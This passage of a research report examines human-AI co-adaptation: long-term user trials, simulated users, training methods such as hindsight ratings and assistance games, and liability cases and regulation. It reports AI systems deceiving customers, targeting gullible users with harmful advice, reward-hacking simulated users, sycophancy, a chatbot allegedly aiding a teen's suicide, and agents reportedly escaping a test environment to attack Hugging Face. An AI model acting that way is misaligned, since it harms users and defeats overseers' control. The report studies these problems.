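The requirements also don't cover changes in what the user considers good work. Before the first session, researchers could ask a programmer to accept or reject 20 sample code changes. Some months later, they could repeat the exercise and have independent reviewers judge the programmer's recent work by the original standards. A programmer who now rejects code they once accepted may have learned something, while one who now accepts untested code may have become careless. Researchers could also test a group that doesn't use the assistant to see how much standards change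 without it. They would still have to decide which changes are improvements, which can be difficult, as the earlier examples of Bob and Diana show.

A good assistant may make too few mistakes for researchers to tell whether users are still checking its answers. If it is wrong once in 100 answers and a user sees 200, researchers can expect only two errors. They can get more evidence by planting errors early and late in the trial and counting how many the user catches. The same method could help settle whether experienced users of Claude Code supervise it more skilfully or just less closely.

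Planted errors can change the user's behaviour. Ten extra errors in those 200 answers would raise the error rate from 1 to 6 percent, and people might start checking more than usual. Researchers can limit this by planting one or two errors per person and recruiting more people.

### Cost and speed

These trials are expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a researcher's account of helping to run the laboratory trial of 153 novices. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year. Leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount, with two estimated at 0.4 million and 2.9 million dollars. The researcher considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are there, which makes crossed designs more affordable.

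A more serious problem is that trials are slow. Companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Medical trials can take even longer. The trial in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran from November 2025 to May 2026. By the time researchers publish such results, many users may have moved on to other models.

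METR's author proposes running thorough trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do. Companies would keep running the benchmarks on every model. This approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, so it doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download. Kulveit and colleagues also reserve trials with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They would first run cheaper tests, starting with the model alone and then adding substitutes for users.

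Neither proposal makes co-adaptation any faster, so a two-week study still can't show how a user's habits develop over six months. If a company replaces its model every two months, no user will spend six months with one version. Researchers could instead test the whole service, including its updates. The results would be closer to what users experience, but it would be harder to tell which version caused a problem.

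Kulveit and colleagues also discuss the objection that people differ too much for results to be reproducible. They suggest that a tester can measure how well an AI adapts to different users, in addition to using large samples and standard procedures, which help make results reproducible. A crossed design measures differences between users as part of the result.

### Privacy and the risk of harm

A trial that follows a pair for months may require access to private conversations, including remarks about friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Moghaddam and Alipour point out that continuous audio and video recording raises similar problems for bystanders, while logs of clicks and edits are less intrusive. Researchers can use such logs to check whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, but the logs are much less useful for finding out whether a chatbot has changed what someone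 wants from a friendship.

Researchers also can't deliberately expose people to serious harm. Bean and colleagues therefore used imaginary patients, which meant nobody in the study felt the stress of a real emergency. They recommend moving to more realistic tests only after models do well with imaginary cases. Even then, realistic tests of the delusional spirals described earlier would be hard to justify.

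A safer option is to compare an ordinary product with a version that researchers expect to be better. The trial of clinical visit preparation does this by comparing a chatbot that has minimal instructions with an AI system designed to help patients prepare. Researchers could test a safeguard against over-reliance in the same way. They would learn whether the safeguard helps, but not how much harm the ordinary product causes compared with no AI. They should plant errors only in practice tasks, where a missed error can't hurt anyone, and tell participants about the errors afterwards.

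### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Using language models to play users would avoid much of the cost and most of the risk of testing with people. Bean and colleagues tested this approach by repeating their experiment with simulated patients, with ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario.

| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
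| Chose the right response | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated users succeeded too often, and they were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find difficult, so researchers couldn't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount. In scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher at choosing the right response, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

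The simulated users were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten users chose the right response or none did. Crossed designs depend on differences between users, so such users could completely hide the interaction between assistants A and B.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hullman and colleagues to warn that current simulations probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and diversity. Tiredness and emotion are likely to matter more over months than in a single conversation. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use simulated users for screening and early design, but not to replace real participants. They expect simulations to improve as more researchers rely on them and study their accuracy.

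Simulated users are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues described earlier, tests with simulated users showed that a model had learned to give harmful advice only to gullible users, a behavior that standard tests had missed. A developer who sees this in a simulation has good reason to investigate, but a simulation without failures is weak evidence that real users are safe.

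Bean and colleagues' simulated patients ran on older models and had one conversation each, so better simulations may be possible. Researchers could test a simulation by adjusting it to fit half the participants in a real trial, then checking whether it predicts the results for the other half. It would need to predict which assistant is safer for which users, and how users' reliance changes from week to week. Researchers would also need to repeat the test for new assistants, because a simulation that correctly predicts how people respond to a cautious assistant may be wrong about a persuasive one.

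## Can a system be trained for good results with its user over time?

Ordinary training on human ratings scores one answer at a time, so an assistant can score well at every step and still leave its user with a poor result. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. A standard model immediately writes a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. The user objects, but the final code still fails. A model that first asks how the user wants to split the text ends up with code that passes every test.

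A language model that judged only the helpfulness of the two opening replies preferred the finished code to the questions. Training on such judgements would have reinforced the mistake.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

CollabLLM instead scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow:

1. The model writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. Another language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each reply. It has a goal in mind, but its instructions tell it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.
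3. The software scores each continued conversation and averages the scores for each reply. In the main experiments, it simulated three continuations of up to two further turns.
4. Training makes the replies with the highest averages more likely.

The score for a conversation is

S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S is success at the task, such as the share of tests the code passes. The middle term penalizes the assistant for making the user read and write a lot of text, and J is another language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how interactive the assistant was. For coding tasks λ is 0.0005, so the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.5.

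Suppose that writing code immediately leads to success in one of three continuations, with 1,600 tokens and an interactivity score of 0.3. Its average is 0.33 − 0.8 + 0.3, or −0.17. If asking a question leads to success in two of three, with 1,200 tokens and a score of 0.6, its average is 0.67 − 0.6 + 0.6, or 0.67. Asking therefore has the higher average, even though the question doesn't solve the task by itself.

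The formula can also favour the wrong reply. If two replies lead to equally long conversations, one that scores 0.4 higher on interactivity wins even if it leads to one more failure in every three conversations. In the simulated tests, interactivity improved much more than results. For a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the training raised the interactivity score on coding tasks from 22 to 52 out of 100, but the pass rate rose only from 9.3 to 13.0 percent. The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate set of questions about stories, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, but it answered only 72 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 percent.

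Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with the trained model, the original model, or the original model with instructions to be proactive. They report 17.6 percent higher satisfaction with the trained model, and its users spent 10.4 percent less time than users of the original. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the trained model rose. One person complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

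This is good evidence that looking ahead improves a single conversation. The participants rated their own documents, though, and each wrote only one. A reward based on the next two turns can't reflect a habit that takes months to form.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Looking further ahead doesn't help if the person giving the rating is mistaken about the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping chatbot whose customers want a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer has. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, it will please customers, who find out only after buying the television.

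Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the customer has learned the outcome. A simulated customer with a particular requirement questions the chatbot about three products, then buys one or none. The software simulates the outcome and tells the customer whether the purchase meets the requirement. The customer then compares this experience with another one and says which was better. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons. Liang and colleagues used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, both to play the customer and to simulate the outcomes.

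Delaying the rating removes a reason for the chatbot to exaggerate. A rating at the end of the chat depends on what the customer expects, which the chatbot can influence. In hindsight simulation, the customer rates the chat after seeing the outcome, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. For example, the chatbot can still talk a customer into buying a television, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

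In the test with people, 200 participants each shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues scored the results on a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scores 0.8.

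| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Yet at the end of the chat they were just as satisfied as the second chatbot's customers, so a company that collected ratings only at that point couldn't have told the two chatbots apart.

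The shopping task suits the method because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation. The method also assumes that the customer's requirement stays the same. If a chatbot turned Bob, from the earlier example, into a conspiracy theorist, he would still approve in hindsight.

### Hiding the goal from the assistant

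In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows, not on ratings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a much larger problem than earlier work had, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In its version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint the assistant can't see. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1, whoever places it.

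Training works as follows:

1. The researchers build a simulated person from recordings of real players.
2. The software picks a house at random, and the simulated person starts to build it alongside the assistant.
3. From the moves so far, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
4. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves by both players, then picks a move that does well on average across the houses it considers possible.
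5. The software compares the predictions with the real blueprint and the person's real moves, corrects the network, and repeats the process with new houses.

If the network gives a 70 percent chance that stone belongs in a position, placing stone there has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. At 40 percent the expected value is −0.2, so the assistant does better working elsewhere until the person's moves reveal more about what belongs there.

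A standard training algorithm failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this "could be dangerous" because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The assistants' performance also depended on which simulated person they trained with. Simulated players trained with a standard algorithm to build as efficiently as possible finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with these unrealistic partners did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a simulated person that combined imitation of real players with some planning and built at about human speed. It drew on only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

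In the final test, 16 people each built the same house several times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with this assistant than alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

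The study did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, because the usual method is hard to apply to single moves in a game. The blueprint also stayed the same while people were building, whereas a user's wishes might change over months. For coding assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest making the hidden goal a set of tests that the user can't see, so that an assistant gains nothing from a bug the user fails to notice. The slow tests that the developer in the first section skipped could serve this purpose.

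### Why the most accurate model can be a worse teammate

These methods change what counts as a good result. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from a different problem: good advice achieves nothing if the user ignores it. In the paper's model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they accept the AI's advice with probability r, the share of their confident decisions with which the AI agrees.

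An invented example with yes-or-no questions shows what follows from this. A person is confident about 50 questions and gets 40 right, and is unsure about another 50 and gets 20 right. The first AI model answers 80 of the 100 correctly, 45 of the confident ones and 35 of the others. It disagrees with the person on 15 confident answers, including all 10 of the person's mistakes. The person ignores these corrections and trusts the model less, so r is 0.7. The team gets

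40 + 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 20 = 70.5

A second model gets only 74 right, 40 of the confident questions and 34 of the others, but disagrees with just 2 confident answers. With r at 0.96, the team gets

40 + 0.96 × 34 + 0.04 × 20 = 73.4

The less accurate model is the better teammate because the person listens to it when unsure.

Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no single model can be best at both agreeing with people where they are confident and correcting them where they aren't. They therefore train a separate model for each task and show the user advice from whichever model is more confident. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right 65.1 percent of the time.

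| AI model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between agreeing and correcting | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the best team result, but the switching system was 7.5 points more accurate alone than with the person. The team therefore lacked complementarity, and someone who cared only about accuracy would let the AI decide alone. The researchers had also stopped training the component models early to leave room for people to contribute.

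Amin and colleagues simulated these team decisions from data on people's accuracy and confidence, using their own formula for trust, so the results depend on whether real people react as the formula predicts. The approach is also risky outside picture recognition, because people trust the agreeing model for repeating what they confidently believe, including their mistakes. The same strategy would be sycophancy toward a user in a delusional spiral, who is confident and wrong.

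### Both sides adapt, within a limit

Li and Song also let the person's side change during training. In their navigation task, the AI moves through an eight-by-eight grid but sees only the nine squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, and both learn what the messages should mean.

The training objective penalises each side for moving too far from its starting policy:

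penalty = λ × max(0, D − τ)

D measures how much the probabilities of the side's actions have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and τ is the largest change allowed without a penalty. Suppose a partner initially follows a suggestion half the time. D is about 0.02 if the partner later follows it 60 percent of the time, and 0.37 at 90 percent. If τ is 0.1, only the second change is penalized. The software keeps raising λ as long as a side's D exceeds τ.

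The 85.5 percent success rate mentioned earlier, compared with 70.3 percent when only the AI adapted, came from tests in which the "human" partner was a neural network. The software could enforce the limit by adjusting that network directly, which nobody can do to a person. Each episode also lasted at most 80 steps. The result shows that two programs can adapt to each other under such a limit, but it is not evidence that people would adapt safely.

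The performance figures may also be unreliable. When Li and Song varied parts of the method, all 15 variants succeeded only 3 to 16 percent of the time, and Li and Song don't explain why these rates are so far below 85.5 percent. The success rate was 6 percent with tight limits and 16 percent with loose ones. These percentages match 2 and 5 successes in 32 attempts, so the difference could be chance and is only weak evidence that tight limits reduce success.

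### One model of the user, two possible aims

All of these methods need a model of the user, because training requires predicting how a person will respond. The same predictions can also help someone manipulate that person. In this invented example, a simulator predicts how 100 customers would respond to two sales replies. The last column adds 1 for each satisfied buyer and subtracts 1 for each dissatisfied one.

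| Reply | Buyers | Satisfied buyers | Score if sales count | Score if customers' benefit counts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate | 30 | 27 | 30 | 24 |
| Exaggerated | 60 | 24 | 60 | −12 |

A company that rewards its chatbot for sales would train it to exaggerate, while one that rewards it for benefiting customers would train it to be accurate. Both companies could use the same simulator, and improving it would help both.

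*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated customer on real conversations, and people could barely tell its conversations from real ones. The paper then used this simulator to score AI systems on both persuasion and the quality of their replies. Better replies did not necessarily lead to more sales, so a developer who trained on this benchmark would sometimes have to choose between them.

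Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it, as when Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out gullible users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants with a learned user simulator and acknowledges this risk.

An assistant can exploit errors in the simulator as well. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent's training reward kept rising while its real competence fell, because it had learned the quirks of its simulated user. Making that user's replies more varied reduced the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that training over several turns doesn't prevent such exploitation either. In simulated conversations with patients, the model learned to ask many questions and offer lists of options because the reward model scored them highly. Penalizing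 each such pattern helped, but the developer has to discover the pattern first.

Two methods from October 2026 aim to make simulated users more realistic. One of them, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trains simulators on logs of real conversations to form a hidden opinion of each reply, then uses these opinions to reward the assistant. The simulators' ratings matched those of real users better than the ratings of a language model that was only instructed to act as a user. But as Liang and colleagues pointed out, a user giving an opinion during a conversation may not yet know how the advice will turn out.

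*MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes guide training, but the assistant has to choose its replies without them. *MIMESIS* freezes the simulator while the assistant learns, which makes training simpler but leaves out the user's side of co-adaptation. The simulated user can react to a reply but can't become more trusting or less skilled as the assistant improves.

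### Limits on influence

One way to limit manipulation is to stop rewarding it in training. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for giving users false expectations about a product, and Liang and colleagues' experiment shows that real customers made better decisions as a result. The method doesn't restrict how far a chatbot may change its users in other ways.

Another option is to limit the model's behaviour, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a model should not agree with false claims more often after training than before. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. For example, if the reward model scores agreement at 5 and a correction at 4.5, a penalty of 0.5 removes the advantage of agreeing. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in support of such a penalty.

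A developer can apply this limit without data on how users change, which fits the view that safety belongs to the model. But the limit relies on software that recognises agreement with false claims, and the model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. It also permits whatever sycophancy the model had at the start, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that misleads its user by choosing which true things to say.

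Kanwal and Tran would use their limit on influence, introduced earlier, to cap how much the system changes the person at each step and in total over a given period. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing what a person chooses in the same situation at different times. Suppose a news app's user initially picks the long article over the short one 60 percent of the time. With caps of 5 percentage points a month and 20 points in total, the app could lower that share no further than 40 percent, and doing so would take at least four months.

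Of these methods, Li and Song's experiment comes closest to testing such caps, but it limited a simulated partner. Testing the caps on real people would be harder, because a user may also start to prefer short articles after having a baby or changing jobs. A comparison group using a version that doesn't adapt would show the app's average effect, but the developer still wouldn't know how much of any one user's change the app had caused.

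## Who is responsible for the harm a pair does?

An AI company may never learn how much of a user's change its product caused, but someone still has to pay for the harm and prevent it from happening again. In the example of the skipped tests, the customers could have been protected if either the assistant or the developer had behaved differently, but that doesn't settle who should have acted.

Courts often assign responsibility among several parties who contributed to an accident. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to find a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman standing beside it and injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla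 said it would appeal.

The driver's larger share of the fault did not excuse Tesla. The percentages also don't measure who could best prevent the next crash. The driver can put his phone away, but only Tesla can change how its cars respond when drivers look down.

### Two ways to misplace blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and its maker. Attributing harm to a pair could encourage this. If a hospital concludes that a doctor and an AI assistant together missed a tumour, it can discipline only the doctor.

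The opposite mistake is to blame only the model and ignore what users know and choose. The developer in the example knew that the instruction to skip the slow tests was meant for one week, but the assistant didn't. A company that had to pay for every harm might also refuse more requests or monitor everyone more closely, which would make things worse for careful users.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has appealed to users' freedom in this way, saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and for "people having the agency" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The appeal is strongest when the user is an informed adult who can easily check the result. It is weaker for a child, and weaker still if the system helped shape the user's choice. Bob, from the earlier example, asks for conspiracy theories only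 after the system has converted him, so his request can't excuse the conversion.

### Who is able to prevent the harm?

The parties differ in what they can know, what they can change and how many pairs they can affect.

| | Can know | Can change | Pairs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own goals and circumstances; often what happened afterwards | Requests, checking, whether to continue | One |
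| Employer or hospital | The task, staff training, local results | Training, workload, rules for checking, choice of product | All those in the organisation |
| Developer | Patterns across users, if it measures them | The model, memory, warnings, updates | All those using the product |

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. If an assistant had a million users and each needed two minutes a week to check its memory for outdated instructions, together they would spend more than 33,000 hours a week. The developer could instead write one feature that makes such instructions expire.

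But the developer doesn't know which instructions are temporary, so a good feature would ask users, when they save an instruction, how long it should last. The developer would be responsible for including the question, and the user for answering it honestly.

A company's knowledge also depends on what it chooses to measure. In a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence has some merit, because a company could detect more such plans only by examining more private conversations. It is weaker for patterns that appear across thousands of users, which a company can measure without reading everyone's messages.

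### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. TechSpot reports that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

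The parents allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and offered to help him write a suicide note. They call ChatGPT a defective product and say OpenAI failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. They also say OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In a filing quoted by Futurism, it argued that to the extent anything caused the death, the cause was wholly or partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It said he had broken the terms of service by using it while underage. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame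 for teen's suicide*.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

The two sides disagree about whether the user or the system was behaving abnormally. Both can cite the 100 referrals as evidence, since they show that the safeguards worked many times but also suggest that the system had detected a user in danger and went on talking to him.

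### When is misuse foreseeable?

Under product law, a manufacturer can be liable even when the user departs from the instructions. In California, a plaintiff can establish a design defect by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or by arguing that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving misuse only if the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

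For lesser misuse, the California Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) that courts can reduce the compensation by the user's share of the fault. If a jury sets the damages at 10 million dollars and finds the user 30 percent at fault, the company pays 7 million.

OpenAI's phrase "in whole or in part" covers both defeating the claim and reducing the damages. To defeat the claim entirely through misuse, OpenAI would have to show that Raine's conduct was unforeseeable. That looks difficult, since teenagers commonly use ChatGPT for homework and users often present forbidden requests as fiction. To reduce the damages, it would need to persuade a jury that a suicidal 16-year-old was partly at fault.

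OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the family sued, that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. This makes a failure after months of use easier to foresee. But the post appeared four months after Raine's death, so the family would still need evidence of what OpenAI knew before he died.

A separate dispute is whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida decided in May 2025 that the Character.AI app counted as one for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another person was partly at fault.

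The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, is more explicit. It covers software and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. Courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after release, as well as its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include a distracted adult's mistakes or a child's behaviour. As in California, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

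No trial has yet tested these arguments in Raine's case. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine's among them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

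### The states' lawsuits

At least ten US states sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Texas sued later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

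The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and damaging users' critical thinking. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot.

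This approach largely avoids arguing over each user's conduct, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public can focus on what the company said and knew. It doesn't have to divide the fault for one death between ChatGPT and the person who died. The remedies can also apply to every pair at once. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from third parties.

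OpenAI replies that it already has protections for teenagers, who need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and that it reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. It says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. A few could still be spending hours on it, and those users are the most likely to develop the habits at issue.

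None of these suits has reached trial. A federal judge returned Florida's suit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and the October suits are only weeks old.

California's suit against OpenAI, by contrast, involves no outside user who might share the blame, so the dispute over whether the harm was foreseeable is only about the company's choices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns OpenAI's own experimental agents, which escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous.

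### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act tries to assign duties before any harm occurs. Three of its rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, bear directly on co-adaptation.

The company that provides the system must assess the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a provider could easily predict that a recruiter might accept a ranking of applicants without reading their applications.

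The provider must also design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This divides the work sensibly, but awareness is a weak safeguard. The Tesla drivers described earlier received frequent reminders and learned to work around them.

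The third rule requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. The rule clearly covers a hiring system that retrains on recruiters' choices after its rankings have shaped those choices. It is less clear whether an assistant that only saves notes, while its model stays the same, "continues to learn" in the Act's sense. The rule also does not require anyone to measure whether the recruiter's standards have shifted.

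These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category anyway. Another part of the Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI that distorts people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

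### Medical devices and the human-AI team

Medical regulators have come closest to assessing the pair. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The seventh focuses on the human-AI team "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in January 2025. That version keeps the focus on the team and refers to the setting where people will use the device.

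The principles are guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring them. But some US approvals apply the idea through binding rules. Manufacturers of certain software that marks suspicious areas on medical images must show that people read the images better with the software. They typically have radiologists read the same scans with and without it. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, by contrast, can often get approval based on its own accuracy and speed.

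Even a test of the team may miss co-adaptation. Radiologists in these studies usually work with the software for a few sessions, under observation, so the results can't show whether they would search less carefully after a year. Detecting that would require the longer trials described earlier or monitoring after approval. The hospital would have to take part, because the manufacturer may never learn what the radiologist decided or whether the patient had cancer.

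### Duties beyond the pair

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the pair is too small a unit. It treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, its user, its developer and society, and calls an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant could serve the developer at the user's expense by encouraging dependence to sell subscriptions, or the user at society's expense by helping someone defraud strangers. It could also serve society at the user's expense by restricting their freedom too much for a collective goal.

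A developer that accepted this view couldn't defend a product by showing that users like it. It would have to look for conflicts between its revenue and its users' interests, and justify its choices to people who never use the product. The framework works well for identifying who has a claim, but it is less useful when claims conflict, for example when protecting a few vulnerable users means monitoring everyone else's conversations.

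*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how a system behaves within the social and psychological environment it creates with a single user, whose preferences and perceptions change within that environment. It describes the risk of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get good ratings or longer conversations in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being.

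Kirk and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships. Besides removing conversation length from the reward function, a developer applying this theory would have to find out whether users can still do the work without help, whether they endorse how their preferences have changed, and whether they are withdrawing from other people. Some of the trials described earlier measured the first and last of these.

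One objection is that a company would then be judging how its users ought to live. An adult may reasonably prefer a chatbot to a difficult relative, or give up a skill that no longer seems useful. A developer could leave more of these judgments to users by showing them the changes and letting them set their own limits, though the system may have influenced users before they set those limits.

Liability law could also discourage the measurements. A company that tracked its users in this way would learn which ones were becoming dependent, and a plaintiff could later use that knowledge against it in court. Its lawyers may advise against the tracking unless courts also hold companies responsible for what they should have found out.
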